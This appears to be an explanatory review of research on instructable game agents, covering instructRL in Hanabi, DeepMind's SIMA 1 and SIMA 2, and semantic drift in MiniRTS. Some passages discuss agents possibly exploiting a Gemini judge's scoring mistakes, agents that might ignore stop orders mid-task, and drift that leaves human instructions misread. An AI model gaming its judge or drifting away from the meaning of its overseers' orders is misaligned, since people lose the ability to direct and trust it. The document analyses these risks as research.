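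The LLM, a version of GPT-3.5, received the instruction, the partner's last move and a yes-or-no question such as "Should I play my card at position 'A'?" An action scored 1 if the LLM answered yes and 0 if it answered no. In the Q-learning version, this makes each approved action e times as probable as each rejected one, giving it an advantage of λ × ln e = λ. Hu and Sadigh started λ at 0.15, compared with the one point that a correctly played card is worth. They halved λ every 50,000 batches of games, so it was below 0.01 in the last fifth of training.

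| Instruction | Q-learning, score out of 25 | PPO, score out of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.96 | 24.25 |
| Colour hints mean "play" | 23.78 | 24.25 |
| Rank hints mean "play" | 23.92 | 24.10 |

These are average scores when each agent plays with a copy of itself, over three training runs. The instruction barely lowered the scores, but it changed how the agents played. Over 1,000 games, the uninstructed Q-learning agent used both kinds of hint to point out playable cards, while the instructed agents strongly favoured the kind named in their instruction. Hu and Sadigh also checked what information the agents had about a card when they played it, because an agent could give colour hints constantly without its partner acting on them. The colour agents relied much more on colour information, and the rank agents on rank information.

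This is good evidence that a designer can use words to choose between two conventions. Surprisingly, such a small advantage was enough. As in Say-Select, the instruction may have worked by influencing early choices. Once both players treat a colour hint as "play", a player who deviates loses points, so the convention can persist as λ shrinks.

The starting point probably helped too. Hu and Sadigh trained these agents from a policy that already played competently, used both kinds of hint equally and had no convention, rather than from scratch. They say this made the agents easier to steer and the results more consistent. It is unknown whether such a weak prior could steer an agent that had not yet learned the game.

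Language contributed little beyond convenience. The LLM's answers matched a simple hand-written rule on all 3,852 questions, so a programmer could have produced the same prior without an LLM. Reaching this accuracy took some work on the wording, including quotation marks around key words, and a plainer version led to errors on about 3% of the questions. These errors had little effect. When an agent trained with one wording was paired with an agent trained with the other, they scored only 0.05 or 0.06 points less than pairs that shared the original wording. Randomly flipping 10–15% of the answers also caused no noticeable loss. Training left the LLM unchanged, so reward could not alter how the LLM interpreted "colour", as can happen when the language model is trained too.

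Both instructions specified a strategy that was already about as good as any other. Hu and Sadigh did not try an instruction that would lower the score, such as "never give hints", and the arithmetic suggests that it would have had little effect on their agents.

### What ten people gained from the instruction

Hu and Sadigh then asked ten people to play Hanabi with the Q-learning agents. Each person played three games in random order: one with the uninstructed agent, one with either the colour or the rank agent without seeing its instruction, and one with the remaining agent after reading its instruction.

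| Partner | Mean score | Games lost | Mean score in the other games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uninstructed agent | 9.80 | 5 of 10 | 19.6 |
| Instructed agent, instruction hidden | 7.80 | 6 of 10 | 19.5 |
| Instructed agent, instruction shown | 18.70 | 1 of 10 | 20.8 |

The last column can be calculated from the other two because a lost game scores zero. Teams that finished their games did about equally well in all three conditions. Nearly all the benefit came from avoiding the misunderstandings that made teams play three wrong cards.

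Training an agent to follow a recognised human convention made it a better partner than the uninstructed agent only when people knew which convention to expect. The instruction had no visible benefit for people who didn't know about it. The result is therefore as much about whether people can predict what the agent will do as about whether it follows the instruction.

It still mattered that the agents followed their instructions, because an agent that ignored its instruction would have misled anyone who read it. But none of the ten participants told an agent what to do. The researchers had chosen both conventions before training, and the participants adjusted their hints to fit, so they could cooperate with an agent but could not change it.

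The study also lacks an important control, because Hu and Sadigh didn't give anyone a verbal summary of how the uninstructed agent played. They could have told people that it used both colour and rank hints to point out playable cards and usually played its newest card. If that had raised the score from 9.80 to about 18, the improvement would have come from the summary, and the instructed training would have been unnecessary. If it hadn't, this would suggest that instructRL produces strategies that are easier to put into words, which would be a real advantage and is what Hu and Sadigh hoped for. The study cannot distinguish these two explanations.

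Some evidence from another task suggests that a verbal summary of an uninstructed agent's experience can help people. Srivastava and colleagues asked 50 students to find their way through a maze in which coloured cells gave clues to the route. Some students first read a rule, such as going south on red cells, that such an agent had produced while learning a similar maze. They needed fewer steps than students who had no help or who had seen a picture of the best route through the earlier maze. But the students solved the maze alone and did not have to coordinate with the agent.

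The difference of 10.9 points between the two instructed conditions is unlikely to be due to chance, since it is about 2.8 standard errors if the conditions are independent. The size of the benefit is much less certain, because each condition had only ten games and a few more or fewer losses would change it a lot. On average, participants gave 6.0 out of 7 for whether the agent's strategy satisfied its instruction and 6.2 for whether the instruction helped. However, they had just read the instruction and may have paid more attention to moves that fitted it.

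Training without instructions can also produce a compatible partner. In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) used more than 100,000 recorded two-player games to train artificial partners that imitate human Hanabi players, then tested other agents with them. An agent trained by off-belief learning, without instructions or human data, averaged 21.04 points with these partners. The same method had produced Hu and Sadigh's starting policy. This score isn't comparable with the 18.70, because the artificial partners imitate members of an online Hanabi community with shared conventions. But it suggests that a good training method can avoid many misunderstandings without instructions.

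### Adding the instruction after training

A user might want to switch a trained agent from colour hints to rank hints. In a preliminary test of this, Hu and Sadigh added λ log p_LLM to the Q values of the trained, uninstructed Q-learning agent, without training it further, and paired it with the instructed agents. At the best λ, its average score rose from 21.86 to 22.04 with the colour agent and from 21.13 to 21.30 with the rank agent. Its score with a copy of itself fell steadily as λ increased.

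A likely reason is that the finished agent's Q values already reflected its own convention. If a hint means "play your newest card" under that convention, the Q values predict a lower score for reading it another way. A small λ is too weak to override those values, and a large λ also worsens decisions that have nothing to do with the convention. So instructRL lets a designer control training but provides almost no steerability.

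An LLM that plays the game directly can receive a convention in its prompt. Dizdarević and colleagues tried this with DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from early 2025. In two-player games, its average score with the human-like partners rose from 5.43 to 9.91 when its prompt described their conventions. In three-player games, the description made almost no difference (14.38 and 14.62). The researchers ran only 100 games per test. The median two-player score was zero with or without the description, so the model still lost at least half of those games. The description changed how the model played in two-player games, but the model was too weak a player for this to be very useful.

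Newer language models play Hanabi better. Hu and Sadigh noted in 2023 that even the largest language model could not play the game at a human level. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) tests 17 LLMs in games for two to five players and reports that a small open model, after further training on Hanabi data, matched strong proprietary reasoning models. A stronger player might make better use of a convention in its prompt, but only a test that swaps one convention for another would show whether a person could choose its strategy.

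### Instructions as rewards, scripts and tips

A later approach is to reward the agent for following instructions. In *ICCO* (2025), a method for controlling several robots, an LLM turns a person's words into waypoints, and each robot's reward is r_task + r_inst, one part for the task and one for following the instruction. If following the instruction earns two points but loses one point on the task, the robot should follow it. An instruction can therefore override the task, which Hu and Sadigh's prior was too weak to do. The designer has to decide in advance how large the reward for following instructions should be.

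A reward must also be able to express what the person asked for. Qian, Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language*, consider instructions about how an agent should do a task, including the order of its subtasks. An ordinary reward r(s, a) depends only on the current state and action, so it cannot depend on the order of subtasks unless the state records what came before. The researchers therefore have an LLM write two rewards. One depends on the previous subtask, the state and the next subtask, and the other depends on how the agent carries out the current subtask. They prove that this pair can express strictly more than a single ordinary reward, and report that agents trained with it follow people's specifications better.

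Even so, an agent can collect a reward written by an LLM without behaving as the text described. *PopGen* (Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens. The researchers wanted a varied set of training partners for cooperative games, and Hu and Sadigh had suggested using instructRL to create one. An LLM wrote descriptions of different playing styles, such as a cook who specialises in bringing onions to the pot. The researchers turned each description into a partner in two ways. In one, an LLM wrote a reward function and they used RL to train an agent on it. In the other, the LLM wrote the partner's behaviour directly as code. A model that can interpret images judged whether each partner's play matched its description.

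The RL-trained agents matched in 43% of cases on average, and the programs in 66%. In a cooperative food-collecting game, the figures were 13% and 61%. The comparison may favour the programs, because the LLM kept revising them until the same kind of judge approved or the attempts ran out. Still, 43% is low, and many of these descriptions require more specific behaviour than a choice between colour and rank hints. Teiletche and colleagues tested the resulting cooperative agents only with scripted partners, and they say a study with people is still necessary.

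*Select-to-Act* places its method in the same line of work as instructRL, but the method gives a person less say over strategy. The agent receives tips about a monster-fighting game. Every ten steps, one policy selects the tip that seems most useful, and another policy acts on it. With one monster and natural-language tips in random order, the agent won 79% of games, compared with 63% for the best earlier method. With two monsters, it won 29%, compared with 24%. The selecting policy learns mainly from predicted reward, so the agent uses the tips it expects to help it win. The experiments included no human partners and did not test whether a person could make the agent follow a different tip.

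The paper also wrongly describes instructRL as relying heavily on real human interactions. Hu and Sadigh trained their agents without any human play and brought in their ten participants only to evaluate the trained agents. Neither *Select-to-Act* nor *PopGen* repeats that study or adds the experimental control it lacked.

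## How well do agents follow instructions in 3D games?

People who played Hanabi with Hu and Sadigh's agents could read an instruction but not give one. Google DeepMind has spent several years on agents that people can instruct by typing while the agent moves around a 3D game. Its 2025 agent, SIMA 2, completes about two-thirds of the tasks in DeepMind's tests. Some of those tasks measure aspects of control that a success rate alone misses, but several important aspects remain untested.

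### From a toy house to commercial games

The work began in the Playhouse, a simulated house full of furniture and toys. In *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (2020), Abramson and colleagues trained agents to imitate pairs of people there, one making requests and the other carrying them out. By 2022 the group had added RL, using a reward model trained on people's judgements of the agent's progress. However, people could only ask for things involving what the house contained.

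SIMA (Scalable Instructable Multiworld Agent) applied the idea to commercial video games. Google DeepMind (2024) announced the first version, now known as SIMA 1, that March and stressed that the aim was to follow instructions in many games, whatever the score. The agent received the screen image and a short instruction, and it produced key presses and mouse movements. It learned by imitating recorded human play. According to Google DeepMind's *SIMA 2* (2025), the announcement of its successor, SIMA 1 learned more than 600 skills, such as "turn left", "climb the ladder" and "open the map".

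### What the words contributed to SIMA 1

*Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds* (SIMA Team, 2024) compares SIMA 1 with an agent trained without language input, a comparison that much of the earlier work lacks. On a set of tasks in *No Man's Sky*, a game about exploring planets, SIMA 1 succeeded in 34% of attempts, the agent without language in 11%, and expert human players in 60%.

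An agent with no access to the instructions succeeded about a third as often as SIMA 1, so SIMA 1 probably needed the instructions for most of its successes. The 11% success rate without instructions may come from things that players often do anyway, such as collecting whatever is in front of them.

The comparison doesn't show how reliably a person could redirect SIMA 1 to a different goal in the same scene. Other tests came closer to measuring this because they included distracting objects or interrupted one goal with another.

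The SIMA Team also had a way to strengthen the influence of the words after training, called *classifier-free guidance*. At each step they ran the policy with the instruction and again without it, then exaggerated the difference. Up to a constant,

log π_CFG(a) = log π(a | s, ℓ) + λ [log π(a | s, ℓ) − log π(a | s)],

where λ sets the amount of exaggeration. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent is facing a tree and the instruction is "turn left". With the instruction, the policy gives turning a probability of 0.45 and chopping 0.55. Without it, the probabilities are 0.2 and 0.8. At λ = 1, the weight for turning is 0.45² ÷ 0.2 ≈ 1.01 and the weight for chopping is 0.55² ÷ 0.8 ≈ 0.38, so the agent now turns with a probability of about 73%.

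The term in square brackets is how much the instruction changes the log-probability of an action. Its average is roughly I(a; ℓ | s), which limits how much a policy can gain from its instructions. For a policy that ignores the instructions, the term is zero, so λ has no effect. SIMA 1 did noticeably worse in several research environments with the guidance turned off, but it still clearly outperformed the agent without language. So the agent had learned to use its instructions, and the guidance increased their effect on its actions.

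### From an instruction to a key press in SIMA 2

SIMA 1 learned language from scratch, so it was limited to the vocabulary of its training data. *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) starts with Gemini Flash-Lite, a small, fast Google model that had already learned from large amounts of text and images, and turns it into a vision-language-action (VLA) model that plays games.

The agent's prompt contains the current instruction, recent images from the screen, earlier messages from the user, and the agent's own earlier replies and reasoning. The agent writes text in a fixed format, which a simple program converts into a short batch of key presses, clicks and mouse movements. It can also write a reply to the user or reasoning for its own use. Like a human player, it has no access to the game's internal data.

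In one example, a user told the agent to go to the house coloured like a ripe tomato. The agent wrote that this meant the red house down the street and walked there. It also followed instructions in French, German and Mandarin, although all its gameplay instructions in training were in English. It chopped down a tree when given an axe emoji followed by a tree emoji. These examples suggest that the language model lets people phrase a request in many more ways. However, the SIMA Team gives no success rates for them, and accepting more phrasings does not give the agent new behaviours.

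The written reasoning could also help a person notice a misunderstanding before the agent acts on it. It calls for caution, however, because SIMA 2 learned from explanations that a larger model, Gemini Pro, wrote after the actions had taken place. Recordings of people playing contain no written reasoning, so the researchers had Gemini Pro add reasoning and dialogue that fitted a relatively small number of successful recordings. When SIMA 2 plays, its reasoning comes before its actions and can influence them, but measuring how much would require changing the reasoning and observing what the agent does.

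### Where the training instructions came from

Most of the training data is human play, which the SIMA Team collected in two ways. In one, a person played freely and then described what they had done. Such a description may match the actions perfectly without having caused any of them.

In the other, one person, the "setter", watched the game and gave live instructions while another, the "solver", played. Xu and colleagues used similar recordings of the strategy game. The setter's instruction always came before the solver's actions, so the data show people acting in response to instructions.

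Even so, an agent may be able to guess the instruction from the scene, as it often can in robot data, because the person giving the instruction will often ask for wood if they see an axe and a tree.

The researchers trained the agent first by imitation, then by RL. Each RL task combined a saved game state, an instruction and a program that checked the result. The agent earned a reward for completing the task or, in some cases, for correctly answering a question about the game.

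The way the researchers gathered these tasks probably helped with control. They placed people in random game states and asked them to suggest several things to do from there. If four instructions are equally likely in a given state, the uncertainty H(ℓ | s) is log₂ 4 = 2 bits, ten times the average in the earlier example with the red and blue balls, so the agent has a real incentive to read them. The researchers also added tasks by finding points in the human recordings where a player had completed a goal and pairing that goal with a nearby state. In those cases the scene may again reveal what the player was about to do. The paper doesn't give the share of tasks that came from each method.

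The SIMA Team added shaped rewards to some tasks, intending to improve instruction following and controllability. Developers of such agents rarely name controllability as a training goal. But the team does not describe the rewards or compare agents trained with and without them, so nobody outside the team can tell whether the rewards worked.

Training Gemini on key presses can damage its language abilities, so the researchers mixed ordinary Gemini training data with the gameplay. After training, the agent scored 8.4% lower than the original model on a coding benchmark, 15.4% lower on competition mathematics and 19.5% lower on graduate-level science questions. The SIMA Team describes these losses as minor, but the last one seems too large to call minor. None of the three benchmarks measures whether the agent still understands a player's requests.

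### How often SIMA 2 succeeds

SiliconANGLE (2025) reports average success rates of 65% for SIMA 2 and 31% for SIMA 1 in the games used for training. This fits the SIMA Team's statement that the success rate roughly doubled. SIMA 1's 31% is not comparable with its 34% in *No Man's Sky*, because the newer tests cover more games and are much harder.

The human baseline is less clear, with SiliconANGLE reporting 71% and other press reports about 75%. The SIMA Team measured people both with and without the agents' time limits, so the difference may come from mixing the two sets of results. The limits matter a lot because some were as short as three seconds, and people often failed because they were inattentive, had a slow connection or used the controls clumsily. "Nearly human" therefore means close to the performance of experienced players under conditions that suited the agent better.

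The researchers also gave the tests to Gemini models without any gameplay training. Flash-Lite succeeded in 3.2% of attempts and the larger Gemini Pro in 7.0%, despite considerable effort on the prompts. Both models could presumably interpret "open the map", so most of their failures must come from turning an instruction into the right sequence of keys. The comparison shows that gameplay training gave SIMA 2 the skill to carry out instructions. SIMA 2 very likely depends on its instructions, given the variety of tasks, but the researchers did not measure how much. They did not repeat the comparison with an agent that receives no language, so there are no figures for SIMA 2 like the 34% and 11% for SIMA 1.

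### Games the agent had never played

The held-out environments were *ASKA*, a game about building a Viking village, and *Minecraft*. The *Minecraft* test used 50 types of task from the MineDojo benchmark, such as collecting coal or fighting a zombie. SIMA 2 completed 26 of them, whereas SIMA 1 completed only two, harvesting dirt and fighting a spider.

The figure of 26 is the number of task types, each of which had 15 different starting worlds. An agent that collected coal in one world and failed in the other 14 could count as completing that type. SIMA 2's average success rate was therefore at most 52%, and SIMA 1's at most 4%. The Decoder's *Deepmind's latest AI agent learns by exploring unfamiliar games and AI-built worlds* (2025) gives success rates of 45 to 75% for SIMA 2 and 15 to 30% for SIMA 1 in the two unseen games. At least for Minecraft, the figures for SIMA 1 and the top of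 the range for SIMA 2 cannot be right.

To find out how hard the tasks were, the SIMA Team recruited people who played video games but had never played Minecraft or *ASKA*. They succeeded on about 19% of their first attempts at 16 of the Minecraft tasks and 32% at 25 of the *ASKA* tasks. The 19% is not comparable with 26 out of 50, because the first is a rate of successful attempts and the second is a count of task types. The researchers warn against reading too much into comparisons with people, who tended to run out of time, whereas the agents explored badly.

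These results provide some evidence of persistence, because the agent keeps some of its ability to follow instructions in a new game. In *ASKA*, SIMA 2 found a campfire when asked to, although the campfires in its training had looked different. The success rates don't show whether it failed because it ignored the instruction or because it didn't know how the game works. Separate scores for reaching an object and using it, like those of Zhao and colleagues, would help.

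### Stopping when the job is done

In older tests, an agent often succeeded as soon as a certain text appeared on the screen, so an agent that opened and closed menus at random could pass "open the map" by accident. For many tasks, SIMA 2 succeeds only if the text stays there for several seconds. This requirement, which the SIMA Team calls persistence, mainly filters out lucky successes. It doesn't test whether control persists through further training.

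Some tasks also limit the number of actions the agent may take after completing the instruction, which tests whether it stops when it is done. A person who asks for a campfire usually doesn't want the agent to wander off afterward and start something else. The researchers prepared SIMA 2 for this by including examples in which the player does nothing once the task is complete.

The third change was to add more chains of instructions, in which the agent receives a new instruction each time it completes the previous one. A chain counts as a success only if the agent completes every step. If the agent succeeds in 80% of steps and the steps are independent, it completes 0.8³ ≈ 51% of three-step chains, so an agent can score low on chains even if it follows single instructions fairly well.

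Chains of instructions also resemble an instruction-swap test, because the right action changes while the scene stays almost the same. For example, an agent that has just picked up a tool would have to guess what to do next if it ignored the new instruction. The resemblance is weaker when the steps follow an obvious order, such as "pick up the axe" and then "chop the tree", because the agent could guess the second step without the instruction.

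In these tests, the agent gets a new instruction only after it finishes the previous one, whereas a person might change their mind partway through. The tests measure whether the agent can take the next instruction, which is easier than abandoning an unfinished task for a different one. The SIMA Team combines the results of these tests with those of other tasks, so readers can't tell how often the agent failed because it kept acting after it should have stopped.

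### Instructions that should last

People often give instructions that apply to everything that follows, such as "stay close to me from now on", but SIMA 2 is not good at following them. The researchers report that the agent by itself usually acts on the immediate task and makes less use of what the user said earlier. Its memory is short because it has to react quickly.

SIMA 2 can be paired with Gemini Pro, which acts as a slower supervisor. Gemini Pro periodically reviews the recent video, then writes an instruction for SIMA 2 and a summary for its own next review. In a demonstration, a user told the combined system to do the opposite of everything they said from then on. It went left when the user said "Go right", and closed the inventory when asked to keep it open.

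The demonstration shows that the combined system can remember an instruction and apply it to later ones. It also raises the question of which instruction should take priority when two conflict. If a user in this situation types "stop", the earlier rule seems to require the agent to carry on. A person would realise that "stop" probably cancels the rule, but nobody tries to cancel it in the published example.

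The supervisor also adds a step between the person and the agent. SIMA 2 now follows instructions written by Gemini Pro, so the person's words matter only as far as Gemini Pro passes them on. An instruction-swap test would have to cover both the person's instructions to Gemini Pro and Gemini Pro's instructions to SIMA 2, because a SIMA 2 that follows instructions well will also carry out a bad summary of what the person wanted.

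### Orders that the tests leave out

In *Valheim*, another of the training games, a skilled agent might hunt a deer on request but still be hard to stop once the chase has begun. The published tests would not reveal this, because they measure whether the agent stays still after it succeeds, but do not include instructions to stop in the middle of a task or measure how long the agent takes to comply.

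There are also no tests of whether agents obey prohibitions. One could ask the agent to gather wood without touching the tree beside the house, and count how often it cuts down that tree. Under the existing tests, an agent that gathered the wood would get full marks even if it cut down that tree. The researchers also don't measure what happens when instructions conflict, for example when one player asks the agent to open a gate and another asks it to keep the gate shut.

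Perhaps the most important omission is instructions that reduce the agent's reward. SIMA 2 is rewarded in training for fulfilling the instruction, so obeying almost always increases its reward. This is a sensible design, and it avoids the problem that Xu and colleagues faced with agents rewarded for winning. But a high success rate doesn't show whether an agent that is also rewarded for collecting ore would obey an order such as "throw away the ore you have just mined". Developers who want an agent that both plays well and takes orders will have to deal with such cases.

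### When Gemini sets the tasks

All the instructions described so far came from people or from systems that passed on people's requests. The SIMA Team also built a training process in which a person doesn't write each instruction. One Gemini model, the *task setter*, uses its view of the game to propose a task that SIMA 2 could probably do. SIMA 2 tries it, and another Gemini model scores a video of the attempt from 0 to 100, where 50 or more counts as success. SIMA 2 then trains on its scored attempts, and the cycle repeats.

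To study the scoring separately, the researchers first used a fixed set of tasks in *ASKA*, such as gathering berries or putting out a campfire. SIMA 2 initially succeeded on fewer than a quarter of them. After several rounds, it reached the success threshold on all of them, and its average score was higher than that of people who had played the game for at least several hours.

The same kind of judge guided the training and gave these scores, so part of the gain may come from agents exploiting the judge's mistakes. The researchers adjusted the scoring instructions to agree with human preferences, but only on a small set of recordings.

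A further experiment is more convincing because it doesn't rely on the judge. The researchers let the task setter choose the tasks and told it to focus on skills needed to progress in *ASKA*. When the scores showed that the agent was weak at using the crafting menu, the task setter assigned more practice. A person then gave the trained agent instructions, and it got much further than the original SIMA 2, building a shelter within an hour. The agent had therefore learned real skills, and it still followed a person's instructions well enough to use them.

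SIMA 2 went through the same process in worlds generated by Genie 3, a model that creates interactive scenes from text or images. It trained in urban scenes and was tested in natural ones, mostly on finding things. Its scores rose on nearly all the training tasks, often by 25 points or more, and on most of the test tasks.

Self-improvement changes the designer's control more than the user's. A user can still type an instruction to the finished agent. The designer now influences the agent's skills through the task setter's prompt and the scoring instructions, while Gemini determines which tasks the agent practises and what counts as doing them properly. The scoring instructions also lower the score for unnecessary actions, which should help with control.

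Self-improvement could also weaken other parts of control without anyone noticing. A task setter designed to promote progress is unlikely to propose "stop", "wait" or "put that back", and an agent that practises for many rounds without such instructions may get worse at following them. The SIMA Team reports no tests of this, though it would be easy to give the agent the same interruptions before and after self-improvement and compare its responses.

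### Later work and outside checks

*From Atari to EVE Online* (Moufarek and Bolton, August 2026) still presented SIMA 2 as DeepMind's agent for this kind of play. DeepMind has begun a research project with the makers of *EVE Online*, a space game in which thousands of people share one world and plans can take months. The work starts on a separate copy of the game without live players. Following an instruction over a long period would matter far more there than in tests that take seconds or minutes.

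The success rates for SIMA 2 all come from Google DeepMind's own tests. DeepMind released the agent only to a small group of academics and game developers, so it is difficult for others to run their own tests.

Google has begun using general Gemini models as players. According to Developpez.com's *Google DeepMind dévoile en aperçu de recherche Genie 4* (2026), Gemini 3.8 Flash can act in the worlds that Genie 4 generates and changes its plan when a user intervenes. If this works as Google describes, the model would be steerable.

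In October 2026, Faldor, Singh and Raileanu of Google DeepMind reported that four agents running on Gemini 4 Argon had finished Minecraft. The agents' only goal was to defeat the Ender Dragon, and they divided the work among themselves. They wrote 2,783 programs and died 605 times in just over 27 hours, according to Engadget's *Google Gemini 4 agents just beat Minecraft with no human intervention* (2026). The low scores of the untuned Gemini models in 2025 are therefore a poor guide to what general models can now do in games, although the two results are not directly comparable. CDN's *Cuatro agentes de IA Gemini se pasan Minecraft sin ayuda humana* (2026) notes that the new agents received structured data about the world and acted through code, without using the screen or keyboard, and that this was one run on the easy setting.

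The run shows how much an agent can do with one instruction, but it shows little about whether a person could have redirected it along the way. The researchers could pause or stop the agents at any time and never needed to, according to 24tv.ua's *ШІ-агенти Google першими у світі отримали унікальне досягнення в Minecraft* (2026). Stopping a program from outside is a valuable safeguard that works even if the agent would ignore a message telling it to stop. It is unknown whether these agents would have obeyed such a message after a day spent pursuing the dragon.

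## Do instructions keep their meaning when the agent is trained to win?

SIMA 2's RL stage rewarded the agent for following instructions, so it usually earned less reward when it misread a word. Developers often reward agents for something else, such as winning a game, and use instructions only to help achieve that. Training such an agent for longer can change how it responds to a word even as its results improve.

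### Orders inside the agent

The main test case is MiniRTS, the strategy game that Xu and colleagues also used. *Hierarchical Decision Making by Generating and Following Natural Language Instructions* (Hu, Gong and colleagues, 2019) introduced this version of the game. Each player gathers resources, constructs buildings and trains an army to destroy the opponent's base. Each of the seven unit types is strong against some types and weak against others. For example, spearmen beat cavalry, cavalry beat swordmen, and swordmen beat spearmen.

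The researchers recorded 5,392 games played by pairs of people. They told the person moving the units to carry out their partner's orders and not to worry about winning. The recordings contain 76,045 instructions, of which 50,669 are unique, including "Send all but 1 peasant to mine" and "If attacked retreat south". (Xu and colleagues' count is lower because they processed the recordings differently.)

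Hu and colleagues then trained two models to imitate the two people. The *instructor* looks at the game and picks one of the 500 most common orders. The *executor* looks at the game and the last five orders, and chooses an action for every unit. Researchers call this a *latent language policy*, because the words are an intermediate step between what the agent observes and what it does. If o is the observation, m the order and a the action, then

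π(a | o) = Σₘ I(m | o) E(a | m, o),

where I is the instructor and E the executor.

The agent with orders played against an agent that imitated the human actions without any language. It won 57.9% of games, lost 30.5% and drew the rest. When the agent without language played a copy of itself, it won 41.2% and lost 40.7%. An executor that treated each order as a single symbol, so that "build 2 archers" had nothing in common with "build 3 archers", won only 49.6%. Much of the benefit therefore came from words that different orders share.

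This design seems to make it easy for a person to intervene, because the executor acts on a written order from the instructor, which a person can read and replace. A different program can also take the instructor's place, as in *Semantically Aligned Task Decomposition in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), where a pretrained language model chooses which units to build in MiniRTS. Both kinds of replacement work only if the executor interprets the words in the usual way.

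Hu and colleagues noticed that even before any RL, the executor sometimes acted without instructions, partly because some of the people it imitated had done so and partly because it had not fully learned how actions depend on instructions. They recommended RL as the next step to improve both models.

### When two words trade places

RL can cause *semantic drift*, in which words lose their ordinary meaning as the agents using them train further for reward. *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift* (Jacob, Lewis and Andreas, 2021) studied this problem in MiniRTS.

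Suppose an instructor and an executor win 80 of 100 games together, a number invented for illustration. They then swap the meanings of "spearman" and "swordman". The instructor now writes "build a swordman" to order a spearman, and the executor trains a spearman. They do the reverse for swordmen. The pair builds the same units at the same moments as before, so it still wins 80 games.

A person now takes the instructor's place, sees enemy cavalry and types "build a spearman", but the executor builds a swordman. Under the game's rules, spearmen have an attack multiplier of 1.5 against cavalry, and swordmen have 0.5. Cavalry have a multiplier of 1.5 against swordmen and 0.5 against spearmen. The person chose the right unit but got one that is a third as effective at attacking cavalry and three times as vulnerable to them.

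The reward gives no signal against this. For a single decision, the expected reward is

J = Σ p(o) I(m | o) E(a | m, o) R(o, a),

summed over observations, orders and actions. R depends on the situation and the action, but not on the order. Exchanging two words in both I and E only changes the sequence in which the terms are added, so J stays the same. As in Say-Select, the reward doesn't favour the natural code, which here is one of 7! = 5,040 ways to match seven names to seven units.

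This explains why the reward would not bring a drifted pair of models back to ordinary English, but not why they would start to drift. If only one model changes its use of a word, the two misunderstand each other and lose games. Jacob and colleagues therefore used a much simpler game to work out when drift begins.

### A game with two messages

In a *Lewis signalling game*, one player has information and the other has to act on it. In Jacob and colleagues' version, the instructor sees a triangle or a square and sends "push red" or "push blue". The executor sees only the message and pushes a button. The pair earns a reward of 1 if the executor pushes red after a triangle or blue after a square, and 0 otherwise.

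Each player has one adjustable number. The instructor sends the correct English message with probability θ_I, and the executor does what the message says with probability θ_E. The pair succeeds if both follow English or both reverse it, so its chance of success is

J = θ_I θ_E + (1 − θ_I)(1 − θ_E).

Training changes each number in the direction that increases J. Leaving out a constant factor that affects only the speed, and treating training as continuous, this gives

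dθ_I/dt = θ_E − ½ and dθ_E/dt = θ_I − ½.

Each player adapts to the other's habits. Adding the two equations shows that θ_I + θ_E − 1 grows exponentially and never changes sign. Both numbers therefore end at 1 and the words keep their meaning if θ_I + θ_E starts above 1, but both end at 0 and the words have swapped meanings if it starts below 1.

For example, an executor might obey 70% of the time at the start, while the instructor sends the correct message only 20% of the time, so the two probabilities sum to 0.9. The instructor improves to about 28% while the executor learns to do the opposite of each message. Once the executor does so more than half the time, training pushes the instructor away from English too. The pair ends with a perfect score, but its messages mean the opposite of what they mean in English.

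If the executor obeys more than half the time, drift here requires an instructor that is wrong more than half the time. Models trained on human recordings should usually start out better than that, so this result alone doesn't predict drift in MiniRTS.

### Why a second task helps

Jacob and colleagues then add a second task with the opposite rewards, blue for a triangle and red for a square. Each task has its own instructor, but they share one executor. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the probabilities that the first and second instructors send "push red" for a triangle and "push blue" for a square. That habit is right in the first task and wrong in the second. Again leaving out a constant factor,

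dθ₁/dt = θ_E − ½, dθ₂/dt = −(θ_E − ½) and dθ_E/dt = θ₁ − θ₂.

The researchers assume that the instructors start as identical copies, so θ₁ = θ₂. Any habit that makes one instructor wrong makes the other right to the same degree, so their effects cancel out and the executor doesn't change at first. If the executor obeys more than half the time, each instructor does better by using the words as the executor understands them, which makes θ₁ rise and θ₂ fall. θ₁ − θ₂ then becomes positive and pushes θ_E up to 1. The instructors adapt to the executor's language, and no drift occurs however badly they start.

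The proof covers only players with a single parameter each and two tasks with exactly opposite rewards. The result also depends on the identical start. Under the same equations, an executor that obeys 70% of the time still drifts if θ₁ starts at 0.3 and θ₂ at 0.65, because both instructors then send the wrong instruction most of the time.

### How much drift there was in MiniRTS

Jacob and colleagues started with Hu and colleagues' imitation-trained models for MiniRTS. In *joint RL*, they trained the instructor and executor together, with a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss or draw. For *multitask training*, they created versions of the game with different attack multipliers, so the best units differed between versions. Each version had its own instructor, which started as a copy of the same model, and three versions shared an executor.

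They then gave the executors random orders to make a named unit and recorded which units they trained. For each name, they calculated the share of units that didn't match, then added these shares together. An executor that always trained the named unit would score 0. This total, the *off-diagonal mass*, was 2.98 after joint RL and a third lower, 1.98, after multitask training. If it covers all seven unit types, the executors trained the wrong unit about 43% of the time after joint RL and 28% after multitask training, averaged over the names.

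Drift may not explain all of the mismatch. Jacob and colleagues give no figure for the executor before RL, and it may already have been making many of these mistakes. The orders were also random, so some probably called for units that the player had no building to produce.

Some words changed more than others. The researchers suggest that "swordman" was especially likely to change because spearmen are slightly stronger overall. An executor that trains a spearman by mistake wins a little more often, so the reward reinforces the mistake even if the instructor used the word correctly. The signalling game leaves out this effect because its two buttons are equally valuable. This kind of drift may be worse for a person than a swap. Somebody who discovers a swap can type the other word, but if both words produce spearmen, there is no way to order a swordman.

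A second test paired each executor with the original instructor, which had only imitated people and never trained alongside the executor. The table gives win rates in the original game, with rates after three times as many training games in brackets.

| Executor's training | With the instructor it trained with | With the imitation-trained instructor |
|---|---|---|
| Joint RL | 65.7% (86.9%) | 48.4% (59.2%) |
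| Multitask | 76.5% (90.6%) | 60.7% (67.2%) |

The multitask executor did better with the unfamiliar instructor, but also with its own. Switching instructors lowered the two executors' performance by similar amounts, 17 and 16 points after standard training and 28 and 23 after longer training. Some of this loss must come from the original instructor's weaker strategy, so the test doesn't isolate drift.

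In the same test, the imitation-trained pair won only 30.3% of its games, and replacing its executor with the jointly trained one raised the win rate by 18 percentage points. An outsider giving orders could therefore benefit from RL despite the drift, because the executor had become better at playing overall.

### What it costs to hold the meaning in place

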